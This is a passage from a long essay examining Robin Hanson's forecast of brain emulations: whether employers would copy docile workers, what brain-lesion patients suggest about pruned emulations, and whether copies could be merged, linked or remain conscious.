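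The stimulant trials give little support to Hanson's view that focus makes people miss opportunities. Volunteers on the drugs tried more combinations in the puzzle and chose them less carefully. If focus had that effect, they might have fixed on one approach and refused to consider others. The Adderall trial found no effect on creativity, so it gives no sign that the drug stopped people from having ideas.

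Still, none of these trials measured whether workers notice problems they weren't asked about, as when a lawyer asked only about the rent in a lease sees that two of its clauses contradict each other. Hanson's argument may be correct for such work. It is weaker for a spur who has an hour to check the rent, since the firm could assign a different copy to look for anything strange in the lease. The firm would still need somebody whose mind could wander, but copies doing narrow tasks could stay focused.

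### Copying robot-like people instead

Employers who want undistracted workers may be able to copy suitable people instead of altering anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued in a review on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people employers copy. Caplan thought that if they copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. He described these people as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve their employers selflessly and without complaint.

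Caplan objected that Hanson often predicts what emulations will do from what humans usually do in similar situations, but also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans, who might not behave like most people. In a shorter Econlib post, Caplan concluded that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI, and that it was silly to discuss their love lives. How tangled a brain is doesn't matter if an employer can find somebody who already has the right temperament, so Hanson's main defense against Alexander doesn't answer Caplan's argument.

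Hanson challenged Caplan to check randomly chosen pages of the book. Caplan picked 23 claims and lowered his estimate of the share that was wrong to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four claims he thought Caplan had misread or hadn't really judged, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's view that emulations would have no real personalities, would never disagree with each other, and would form groups only when ordered to.

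Hanson agreed that employers would look for the most productive people, but said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and asked Caplan to name any who were. He had drawn on dozens of productivity studies for the book and had never seen one claim that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he added that temperament and working hours have varied a great deal without making people unrecognizable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week, and historians still understand them by comparing them with people today.

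Hanson later reported in *The Future of Slavery* that psychologists group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. People with these traits tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to new experience. Of these tendencies, only agreeableness is generally associated with higher productivity. *Employers’ Demand for Personality Traits* (2023) also supports Hanson. It found that employers mainly advertise for people who are extroverted, conscientious and open to experience.

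But those employers hire people who must deal with customers and colleagues for years. A spur who works alone for an hour may not need to be extroverted. The same paper found that firms looking for conscientious workers are less likely to offer incentive pay, perhaps because such workers need less encouragement. Caplan makes a stronger version of this point in *Robin's Turing Test*, on the blog Bet On It, where he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything frightening them into obedience.

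Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, found problems with some versions of the argument. One pointed out that docile workers have no advantage in accepting low pay if every emulation must accept the market wage or not run at all. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* imagined emulations who earn only 0.1 percent more than they cost to run. If watching them costs as much as that margin, an owner makes nothing by enslaving them. The commenter was arguing against slavery, but the point also gives employers a reason to choose reliable people, who work well when nobody is watching and need not lack a personality.

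Caplan also thought that employers could motivate emulations with threats. Hanson replied that pain works mainly for routine physical labor, and that nobody gets the best out of today's most productive people by threatening them. Caplan answered that this was only because they could quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. He added that an employer with many copies of one person would know exactly how much each could do, and so could set quotas without punishing people for missing impossible ones. His point about quotas is good, but one Soviet project is weak evidence about creative work in general. Hanson's reading on slavery suggests that owners usually gave more freedom and some rewards to slaves who did complex jobs.

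### How far selection would narrow the range of minds

Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, out of perhaps ten billion. How strange those few hundred would be depends on how closely other traits go with productivity. Suppose that productivity follows a bell curve and that employers copy the top 500 people. They would be about 5.5 standard deviations above the average. For any other trait on a bell curve, their average would differ from everyone else's by about

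5.5 × r

standard deviations, where r is the correlation between that trait and productivity.

If docility correlated with productivity at 0.1, the average emulation would be more docile than about 71 percent of humans. At 0.3, it would be more docile than about 95 percent. If Hanson is right that docile people tend to be less productive, emulations would be less docile than most humans. A bell curve is unreliable this far from the average, but the calculation suggests that selecting for productivity would produce unusual people rather than robots. To get workers as docile as Caplan's, employers would have to select for docility directly and accept people who were less productive in other ways.

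The loss of variety would be severe in any case. A commenter on *Caplan Audits Age of Em* expected selection to favor a kind of nerdiness and leave only a narrow range of personalities. If a trillion emulations belonged to 500 clans, there would be an average of two billion copies of each person. The copies would have different experiences, but their temperaments, senses of humor and ways of falling in love would all come from those 500 people. Each of the 500 could still have a complete human mind, because selecting which people to copy doesn't remove anything from their minds.

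Employers can also select only from people who exist. Some people enjoy working 75 hours a week, but they still sleep, get distracted and care about things other than work, so employers who wanted to eliminate those traits would have to alter these people. Choosing the right people first could make this easier. Alexander feared that employers would copy only the small minority who accept such changes. Those people don't need to be robot-like. One brilliant and lively lawyer who sees nothing wrong with her employer controlling her reward center would be enough to found a clan.

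## What people keep when brain tissue is missing

Some people live without large parts of their brains, because those parts never developed or because they lost them to disease, injury or surgery. Nobody has run an emulation of a person with parts left out, so these people are the nearest thing to partial emulations that anyone has observed. They can show whether someone missing a lot of brain tissue still thinks, works and has experiences.

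### Growing up without a cerebellum

The cerebellum sits at the back of the skull, under the rest of the brain. It coordinates movement and also contributes to language and planning. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who had none. She had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She hadn't stood unaided until she was 4 or walked until she was 7, and she never ran or jumped. Nobody could understand her speech until she was 6, and she didn't go to school. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words and had a mild mental impairment. But her understanding and use of words were intact, and she was married with a daughter.

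Others with little or no cerebellum have held jobs. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant of 55 who learned that she had no cerebellum only after she sought help for back pain. She had fallen and broken bones many times, and her voice was flat and hoarse. The other patient was a retired mechanic of 70 whose speech had always been very hard to understand. *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (Boyd, 2010) describes H.C., who died in 1939 at 76. Anatomists dissecting his body found by chance that he lacked nearly all of his cerebellum. His death certificate lists him as a manual laborer, so he could evidently do physical work, although nobody recorded how well he moved when he was young.

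These workers are probably unusual. According to Yu and colleagues, most people known to lack a cerebellum are infants or children with severe mental impairment and other malformations. Of the nine living patients they compared, only three had normal mental development.

Losses can also appear late. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-year follow-up of a girl who lacked most of her cerebellum. At 5 she had a mild intellectual impairment and related well to other people. By 11 her verbal memory had declined, and by 15 she was much less able to manage daily life and could not complete the full set of tests. Her cerebral cortex was also malformed, so the missing cerebellum may not explain the decline. Still, an employer who tested an altered emulation for a month could miss a problem that takes years to develop.

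### Eighty percent of the neurons, perhaps 4 percent of the cost

To an employer who counted neurons, the cerebellum would look like the obvious part to leave out. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that an adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 69 billion of them in the cerebellum. Omitting it would therefore remove

69 / 86 ≈ 80 percent

of the neurons. If hardware costs fell by the same share, the cut would pay even if the worker's output fell by three quarters.

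They would fall much less, because most of the computation in a brain simulation goes into connections. Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which receive only about four connections each, compared with thousands for a typical neuron in the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells receive a huge number of connections, mostly from granule cells, but there are far fewer of them. The table uses round textbook figures.

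| Cells | Number | Incoming connections per cell | Total connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells | 69 billion | 4 | 0.3 trillion |
| Purkinje cells | 15 million | 150,000 | 2.3 trillion |
| Cortical neurons | 16 billion | 7,000 | 112 trillion |

On these figures, the cerebellum has 80 percent of the neurons but only about 2 percent of the connections. If connections account for 98 percent of the computation and the neurons themselves for the rest, as in the straightforward simulation described earlier, leaving out the cerebellum saves

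0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 4 percent.

Estimates of the number of Purkinje cells and their connections vary, and the table omits the smaller cell types, so the true saving could be several times larger, but it would still be far below 80 percent.

A cut that saves 4 percent is worth making only if the worker loses less than 4 percent of her output. An emulated accountant wouldn't need good balance in a virtual office, but slurred speech or slightly worse planning could easily lower her output by more than that. The cerebellum's wiring is very regular, so engineers might do better to replace it with simpler software than to leave it out.

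### Living with one hemisphere

Removing half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, would save far more, almost half of an emulation's hardware. This would be profitable if output fell by a smaller share. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere in people whose severe epilepsy starts on that side of the brain.

Some patients do very well. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six adults who had lost a hemisphere to surgery between the ages of 3 months and 11 years. On a scale where the population average is 100, they averaged about 105 for verbal comprehension and 85 for perceptual organization, which involves reasoning about shapes and patterns. Two had lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people, and they still scored 101 and 109 for verbal comprehension. This pattern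 of abilities would suit a contract lawyer, whose work depends more on language than on reasoning about shapes.

The researchers also scanned the six at rest to see which brain regions were active together. Regions that form a network in other people still formed one, but the links between different networks were stronger than in most of 1,482 healthy volunteers. Kliemann and colleagues suggested that these links might help one hemisphere support a whole mind. But the participants with the most cognitive difficulties tended to have the strongest links, so strong links could also mean that the brain had compensated less well.

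*Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) examined the social abilities of four adults with one hemisphere. They scored in the average range on a test of perceiving and reasoning about emotions. They made small talk and laughed at the experimenters' jokes, and in a short meeting a stranger might not have noticed anything unusual apart from a weak arm and leg. But all four described some difficulties in everyday social life, such as having few friends or misreading nonverbal signals. Such difficulties would matter less for a spur, because all its meetings are short.

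The 2019 study deliberately recruited people who functioned well. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports worse outcomes among 26 people who had had a hemisphere surgically disconnected. It lists IQ scores for 22 of them, ranging from 47 to 102. The median was 77, which is lower than about 94 percent of the population. Eight scored below 70.

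Few patients with losses this large find work. *Epilepsy and Employment in Europe* describes research by Hoppe on people who had epilepsy surgery as children. Of those who had surgery on one lobe, 76 percent had jobs, compared with 10 percent of those who had surgery on several. At one hospital that followed up its hemispherectomy patients, five of the 24 who were over 18 had paid work.

This also shows a weakness in the simple rule for when a cut pays, which treats output as a quantity. A lawyer whose IQ fell to 77 probably couldn't draft contracts at all, let alone three quarters as many as before, and two of her could not do the work of one competent lawyer.

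But missing tissue is only part of the reason these patients struggle. Many had seizures for years, some still took drugs for them, and the remaining hemisphere isn't always healthy. *Determinants of functional outcome after pediatric hemispherotomy* (2023) found that only 30 of 69 children with abnormalities in the remaining hemisphere could speak. A healthy lawyer's emulation would have none of these problems. On the other hand, the surgeons removed or disconnected hemispheres that disease had already damaged, so the patients lost less from the operation than she would.

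Savings of this kind might not combine either. A remaining hemisphere needs spare capacity to take over the work of the missing one, and it might have none left if engineers had already deleted half of its connections to save memory. An employer who made both cuts therefore couldn't count on getting a usable worker for a quarter of the price.

### Losing half a brain as an adult

Most of the patients above had years to adapt while they were growing up, but an emulated worker would normally be a copy of an adult, and her employer could remove a hemisphere overnight. Radiopaedia's *Cerebellar agenesis* notes that people born without a cerebellum may have less trouble moving than people whose cerebellum is damaged later.

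*Hemispherectomy in adults and adolescents* (McGovern, Moosa and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 47 patients who had the surgery after the age of 16. Of the 19 who completed psychological testing, 17 were stable or better afterwards. But 87 percent of the 47 had suffered the original brain injury before they were 10, so their brains had probably moved many functions to the healthy side long before the operation.

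Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a closer parallel, a man who was healthy until a stroke at 39 destroyed nearly all of his right hemisphere and left him barely responsive. Two years later he could walk with a cane but couldn't see the left half of his visual field. After three years he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. At 45 he was fully alert and spoke fluently, and most of his test scores were in the low normal range. He did clearly worse than average only at recognizing incomplete pictures, scoring 8 out of 20 when the normal average is 13.

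An adult can suddenly lose half the cerebrum and still do skilled work, but this is only one man, and the researchers chose him because he had recovered well. He also kept his left hemisphere, and a lawyer who lost that one would probably do much worse. Fisher and colleagues found the same strong links between his brain networks as in the people who had surgery as children, which suggests that an adult brain can reorganize too, but they had no scan from before the stroke to compare.

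Earlier surgery is not always better for children. In *Determinants of functional outcome after pediatric hemispherotomy*, children were more likely to speak after surgery if they were older when they had it, and less likely if they had lived with epilepsy for longer.

Slow recovery would matter less to an employer of emulations than to a hospital patient. At a thousand times human speed, three years of recovery take about 26 hours. That is about 26,000 subjective hours of hardware use, or about a minute and a half per copy if the firm then makes a million copies of the recovered worker. The firm could also try different kinds of rehabilitation on different copies and keep the best result. The need to rewire makes it risky to remove tissue all at once, but it doesn't make a partial emulation unprofitable as long as the emulation can still learn. The recovering emulation would still have to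 live through those three years, as would each copy whose rehabilitation failed.

### The half that stays in the skull

The accountant, the graphic designer and the adults in Kliemann's studies were all plainly conscious, so people can be conscious without a cerebellum or without one hemisphere. If faithful emulations are conscious, an employer who pruned an emulation to run on about half the hardware to save money would not necessarily end her experience.

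These cases don't show how much more she could lose. All of these people kept at least one hemisphere and the deep structures connected to it, and a part that works alongside those may not work alone. Hemispherotomy comes close to testing this. Surgeons disconnect the diseased hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. It then receives almost no information from the senses and can't move the body, so nobody can test it by asking questions.

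*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports scalp recordings of electrical brain activity in ten children before and after surgery that disconnected part of the cortex, including a whole hemisphere in seven of them. While the children were awake after surgery, the connected side showed normal waking activity, but the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep or anesthesia. In some children, these waves were still present years later. The team provisionally concluded that the isolated cortex had little or no awareness.

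Bauer and colleagues, however, found some evidence of awareness in the isolated hemisphere. In eight patients, they could measure its default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people remember, plan or daydream. Much of the network was still active together. They consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The evidence is weak because, as Colombo and colleagues note, such networks can also persist in deep sleep, general anesthesia and coma.

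The slow waves suggest that cortex falls into something like sleep when it loses its connections to the rest of the brain. One region of a lawyer's cortex, run on its own, would therefore probably be unable to draft contracts unless an engineer supplied the signals that normally keep it awake. Nobody knows whether those signals would restore experience as well as the ability to work.

### Working without new memories

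People with dense amnesia form few lasting memories but keep much of the rest of their minds. Their impairment is narrower than a complete inability to learn, which would make an emulation nearly useless even for an hour.

*Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia* (Talmi, Caplan and colleagues, 2015) tested nine patients with amnesia from causes such as brain infections, burst blood vessels and a head injury. Their intelligence ranged from average to well above average, and they could repeat a string of digits as well as healthy people. But after a long delay, most recalled at most one word from a list.

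The loss was partial. In the main experiment, participants did arithmetic after every word so they couldn't keep the latest words in mind. The patients still remembered the last words better than the middle ones, by about as much as healthy participants did. Their recall fell behind only after the first word they produced, perhaps because recalling one word interfered with the next.

Henry Molaison, the most famous amnesic patient, shows what this might mean for a job. In 1953, a surgeon removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. His intelligence stayed above average, but he forgot most new events as soon as something distracted him. Brenda Milner and colleagues reported in 1968 that he had a supervised job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and that he couldn't describe the work, the workplace or the route there. He could still learn some skills.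 Over three days he became much better at tracing a star while looking at his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practicing.

A spur with Molaison's brain damage could sort photographs but not check a long lease. The parts he lost are a small fraction of the brain, so removing them would save little computation and make an emulation unfit for most office work. This supports Hanson's view that a small brain region can matter a great deal.

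Amnesia is a poor guide to how an intact spur's life would feel, because Molaison kept forgetting what had just happened. He still had conversations, did crossword puzzles and cared about other people, so a mind can have experiences without forming lasting new memories.

### Clever people who decide badly

Alexander expected employers to suppress feelings that distract emulated workers. The closest human cases are people with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR, who lost much of this region when surgeons removed a tumor. He still had a very high IQ and did well on standard tests. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt after a reckless business venture and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating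 and management and still not decide where to eat.

Damasio came to believe that EVR decided badly because he no longer had the feelings that make some options seem wrong. In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a card game to test patients like him. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such large penalties that a player loses $250 for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but earn a player $250 for every ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with smaller payments, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the losing ones. In later experiments, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, sometimes before they could explain what was wrong with it.

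Other researchers doubted that this showed feelings guiding decisions. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004 and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Their main problem may therefore be that they don't change their behavior when it stops working.

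If Damasio is right, an employer who suppressed a lawyer's feelings would damage her judgment. If Fellows and Farah are right, the employer might be able to remove some feelings safely, but not her ability to drop a negotiating strategy that has stopped working. Either way, there is good reason for Hanson's caution, because a fairly small cut could do great harm that ordinary tests of ability would miss, as they did with EVR.

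The argument is weaker for spurs, because EVR had the most trouble with open-ended choices, such as whom to trust with his savings, and an hour's task involves few of those. Some tasks may even go better with less feeling. In 2005, Baba Shiv, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best strategy was to bet every time. Healthy players often held back, especially after a loss. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet more often and finished with more money.

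That result shows that patients can be a misleading guide to what an employer could achieve. Tumors and strokes damage places no employer chose, and surgeons operate to stop seizures rather than to raise output. A firm that could test thousands of cuts on a healthy emulation might find some that work much better than anything in the medical literature. But the accountant without a cerebellum only had to be good enough for her job, while a partial emulation would have to earn more per unit of hardware than copies of the best whole accountant anyone had scanned.

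## Merging copies back into one mind

An employer who uses spurs saves on hardware but loses most of what the spurs learn. If an engineer could add a spur's memories to those of the original lawyer, the lawyer would remember the spur's hour and keep what she learned. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson treats merging as a variation on the main scenario, so most of his forecasts about spurs assume that nobody can merge copies.

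Merging would change which jobs suit spurs. Suppose again that hardware costs h per subjective hour, that a lasting worker costs kh per working hour, and that an hour's work teaches her something worth L. If merging costs m per spur and preserves a share r of what she learned, the spur is cheaper when

h + m + (1 − r)L < kh.

Suppose workers in a trade improve so quickly that an hour's learning is worth 3h, and a lasting worker has a 12-hour day, so k is 2. Without merging, a spur costs 4h in hardware and lost learning, twice as much as the lasting worker. If merging costs 0.1h and preserves 80 percent of the learning, the spur costs 1.7h, less than the lasting worker's 2h. Spurs could then take over skilled work that would otherwise go to emulations with long careers.

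### Adding up the changes

Two copies of the lawyer start with identical connections between their neurons, and those connections change as each copy learns. The obvious way to merge the copies is to calculate how much each one's connections have changed, then add both sets of changes to the original.

This works perfectly in a simple model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. A Hopfield network has N neurons, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern x of on and off states. To store it, the network adds

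xᵢxⱼ / N

to the connection between every pair of neurons i and j. To recall it, someone sets the neurons to a damaged version of the pattern. Each neuron then keeps switching to whichever state the signals from the others favor, and the network usually settles into the complete pattern.

The amount added to each connection doesn't depend on what the network has already stored. Let W be the original's connections, and let A and B be the changes that store two new patterns. One copy learns the first pattern and becomes W + A, and the other learns the second and becomes W + B. Adding both changes to the original gives W + A + B, the same network that would result if a single copy had learned both patterns, in either order.

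A network can hold only a limited number of patterns, though. When a network of N neurons recalls one of P random patterns, each neuron receives a signal of strength 1 toward the correct state, plus interference from the other patterns with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). With 1,000 neurons and 138 patterns, the interference is about 0.37 and initially pushes about 0.4 percent of neurons into the wrong state, which does little harm. With 1,000 patterns, the interference is as strong as the signal and initially pushes about 16 percent of neurons into the wrong state, and those errors cause further errors. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in the 1980s that recall collapses beyond about 0.138N patterns.

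A thousand spurs with one memory each therefore can't all merge into a network of 1,000 neurons. Trying would also ruin the original's older memories, because every stored pattern interferes with every other. If she already had 100 memories, only about 38 spurs could add theirs. A single network that learned all the patterns itself would fail in the same way, so copying doesn't cause the problem. Holding a thousand patterns would take about 7,250 neurons and, because each neuron connects to all the others, more than 50 times as many connections.

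Human brains hold far more than 138 memories, but they might still have trouble with the amount of experience that merging could add. The copies of Hanson's plumber work a total of 2,000 hours a day, and a century of 12-hour working days is 438,000 hours. A plumber who merged with every copy would therefore gain a century's worth of work experience in about seven months, which would be a problem if accumulated experience is what eventually makes emulations too inflexible to compete.

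Copies who do similar work create another difficulty. Suppose forty copies of the lawyer check forty leases from one landlord. They all learn that he hides a fee in the last clause, and each also learns something about her own lease. Adding up their changes stores the common lesson at forty times the normal strength. In a 1,000-neuron Hopfield network, the common lesson would then drown out an individual lesson about 40 percent of the time. Averaging the changes would keep the common lesson at normal strength but weaken each individual lesson to a fortieth. To avoid both problems, an engineer would have to know which changes record the same lesson, and may not be able to tell from the connections alone.

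### Why a brain would be harder

What people learn depends on what they already know. If a copy of the lawyer discovers in the morning that a client always bluffs, she will learn different things from the afternoon's negotiation than she would have otherwise. An engineer who adds the copy's changes to a brain that has also changed in other ways can't assume that they will have the same effect there. Skills also share connections in the brain. Practice at bargaining hard and practice at calming anxious clients might change some of the same connections in opposite directions, so that a lawyer with both sets of changes does neither job well.

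Nobody has merged two brains, but engineers often merge artificial neural networks that began as copies and then trained on different tasks. A shared starting point makes this much easier, because networks that start differently may use different neurons for the same job, and an engineer first has to find out which neurons correspond. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) developed a method for matching neurons across several networks at once. Merging an emulated lawyer with an emulated plumber would require this step, but merging copies of the same lawyer could skip it.

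Even copies become harder to merge as they drift apart. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of an image-recognition network, each on a different task, such as identifying cars or traffic signs. The copies averaged 88.4 percent on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0 percent after 2,048. Yet three common merging methods scored about 3 points higher with the less-trained copies. The best merged network scored 84.6 percent. Horoi and colleagues found that late in training the copies mostly memorize a few difficult examples, and that most of these are lost in merging.

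This is good for spurs, who have only an hour to drift apart, but worse for an employer who wants an expert, since clients pay experienced lawyers largely for remembering unusual cases.

Frequent merging might help. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), copies of a language model trained separately and usually combined their changes every 30 steps. Longer gaps generally made the result worse, but less so for larger models, which is encouraging for something as large as a brain. But *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) notes that dividing a fixed amount of training among more copies lowers quality. A thousand lawyers who each work for an hour and then merge would probably also learn less than one who works for a thousand hours, because none of them can build on what the others are learning.

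The benefit of adding more copies also runs out. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, merged between two and ten copies of a language model. With one method, the score on a set of math problems rose from 11.8 with two copies to 15.8 with four, then fell to 15.4 with ten. In their simplest mathematical model, merging n copies with equal weight achieves 1 − 1/n of the possible reduction in random variation, which is 75 percent with four copies and 90 percent with ten. They also found that merging copies trained on different subjects helped more than merging copies trained on the same one. A firm would therefore gain least from merging forty copies of a lawyer if they had all checked similar leases.

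Some merges fail badly. According to *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), standard training on one task does nothing to limit its effects on other tasks, and *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) describes the results of merging as highly unpredictable. An employer could test each merged lawyer and return to an archive copy if she failed. A test lasting a subjective hour would add just a minute and a half of hardware time per spur to a merge of forty spurs, but it would catch only obvious damage. Each merge also needs its own test because it combines a new set of changes, whereas a firm that finds a profitable mind tweak can use it a billion times.

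More crudely, the firm could avoid combining connections by recording everything the spur saw and heard, then having the original live through it. That takes another hour of hardware, which brings the total to 2h, the same as for a lasting worker with a 12-hour day. The saving would disappear unless the original could learn from a much shorter version of the recording.

### Hanson's objection

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that specialized copies might be hard to combine into one mind with all their skills. If so, a superorganism that restarts everyone from one saved mind would lose the benefit of having specialists.

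The experiments on artificial networks partly support Hanson. Merged networks often do somewhat worse on each task than the specialists, and the gap can grow as the specialists improve. But the loss is often only a few points, and merging copies trained on related subjects can improve performance. On one chemistry task, a single trained copy of a small language model scored 49, and Wang and colleagues raised the score to 59 by merging three copies trained on physics, chemistry and biology.

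Hanson's objection is also strongest for copies who have spent years in different careers. A firm might never be able to merge a veteran negotiator with a veteran litigator, but it might still be able to merge spurs who split that morning. It could keep both specialists and merge each one only with her own spurs. That would save some of the learning otherwise lost when spurs end, while keeping the variety Hanson wanted to protect.

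### Linking brains while they run

Another approach is to connect minds instead of combining their memories afterwards. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, took the idea from the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. They argued that cutting this bundle leaves a patient with two conscious minds, so linking two people's brains with millions of similar connections should produce one mind that can use both people's knowledge. With emulations, a programmer could add the connections in software.

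The effects of cutting the corpus callosum are less clear than this suggests. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients who had undergone the surgery could say where an object was, or point to it with either hand, wherever it appeared in their field of view, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. If it is unclear whether cutting these connections produces two minds, it may also be unclear whether adding connections between copies would merge them into one.

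Sotala and Valpola expected linked brains to share a single focus of attention because of a process called biased competition. Each area of the cortex can interpret its input in several ways, and the interpretation with the most support from other areas tends to win. Since the areas influence one another, much of the cortex ends up representing the same object. Two brains with enough connections could also lead each other to represent the same object, but only after learning what each other's signals mean. Copies of one lawyer should learn this more easily than strangers, because their brains still represent most things in the same way. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states.

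Sotala and Valpola preferred to link people through an exocortex, an artificial extension that would work like extra cortex. They thought this was feasible because the cortex seems to use roughly the same algorithm everywhere. In young animals, for example, auditory cortex develops visual representations if surgeons reroute signals from the eyes to it. Joining a brain to its exocortex would take at least days, and more likely months or years. After that, several trains of thought could run on one shared set of connections, so anything learned in one would be available to the rest.

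Shared connections would leave no separate memories to merge later. But the exocortex would have to combine the changes from each train of thought as they happened, and Sotala and Valpola don't explain how it would avoid the interference that occurs in merged networks. They admit that they gloss over many implementation details.

Linking brains directly also makes little economic sense for spurs. Two linked brains need twice the hardware of one but, if Sotala and Valpola are right, attend to only one thing at a time. If the link ends, each mind loses access to the other's knowledge, except for what it learned while they were connected. An employer who wanted permanent access to a thousand spurs' memories would have to keep a thousand brains running, which defeats the purpose of ending the spurs.

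Linking makes more sense for people with different expertise, because what they discover together could be worth paying for two brains. Sotala and Valpola imagined an economist linked to a physicist, who might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about.

### One lawyer or several

If an engineer managed to merge two copies of the lawyer after an hour apart, she would probably be one person who remembered spending the same hour in two places. This could confuse her, but she would have a whole mind and more experience than either copy.

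Merging would also make ending a spur much less like killing her. Someone would remember her hour and could carry out the intentions she formed in it, so she would have Parfit's relation R to a person who lives on. Parfit also discussed the fusion of two quite different people, and suggested that their conflicting desires might cancel or weaken each other. Copies who had been apart for an hour would have few such conflicts. But if one spur in forty decided during her hour to quit, the lawyer made by averaging all forty might barely feel the wish to leave.

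The spur might also know things that the original must not. A police spur who had read someone's private files could not merge without defeating the purpose of using her. Sotala and Valpola warned that an enemy could create a deliberately flawed mind in order to merge it with a target. Corrupting a spur before a merge could affect the original and every later copy, whereas deceiving a spur that never merges affects only one task.

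Merging unrelated people raises harder questions. Sotala and Valpola use the example of two men, Albert and Bob, who merge into "Albob". On some theories of personal identity, Albob is both men. On others, a person survives only if nobody else has an equal claim to be the same future person, so Albob would be someone new and the two men would no longer exist. Either way, Albob might feel like both of them, since he would remember both lives.

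Copies that were linked but not fully merged could remain separate people who share some of their experiences. The closest human case may be Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins with a bridge of tissue between their brains. In a 2011 article for The New York Times Magazine, Susan Dominus reported that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. Sensations seem to pass between the sisters, yet they have different tastes and personalities. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on work with Luke Roelofs, the philosopher Jeff Sebo suggested that connected minds could upset the individualistic way people think about what they owe each other. If both twins feel one twin's headache, for instance, it isn't obvious whether it should count once or twice.

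Sotala and Valpola also described a more extreme outcome. If merging makes minds more productive, those who care least about staying separate will merge most, earn most and come to dominate the population. Minds might then trade memories as freely as bacteria trade genes, until almost everyone knew the same things and differed only in their basic goals. This would require engineers to transfer memories between unrelated people, ideally without transferring preferences, which Sotala and Valpola listed as an open question. Merging recent copies of one person is much easier, so clans would probably merge internally long before the boundaries between them disappeared.

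If engineers learned to separate memories from preferences, an employer could choose which parts of a spur's hour to keep. It might add what a lawyer's spur learned about a lease to the lawyer's memory and leave out the spur's boredom or her anger at being ended. After enough merges, the lawyer could have thousands of hours of experience and no memory of having minded any of them. She could still feel bored or angry, but her employer would have removed much of the evidence that might lead her to refuse the next job.

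## Would a pruned mind still be conscious?

Hanson forecasts how emulations will work, trade and make friends, but he mostly declines to argue about whether they will be conscious, that is, whether it will feel like anything to be one. He can predict an emulated lawyer's wage without settling that question, because her wage depends on the contracts she drafts and not on what drafting them feels like. But we would need more than his forecasts to know whether a cheap, pruned version of her could suffer.

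### From acting human to having experiences

Hanson's forecast implies conscious workers only if we also assume that a system has the same experiences as a human brain when its parts affect one another in the same way, whatever they are made of. Functionalists accept this assumption, but biological theorists reject it because they think only living tissue can be conscious.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively proposed that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that the emulated person would survive in it much as people survive a coma. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers leaned toward functionalism. He conceded that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but pointed out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

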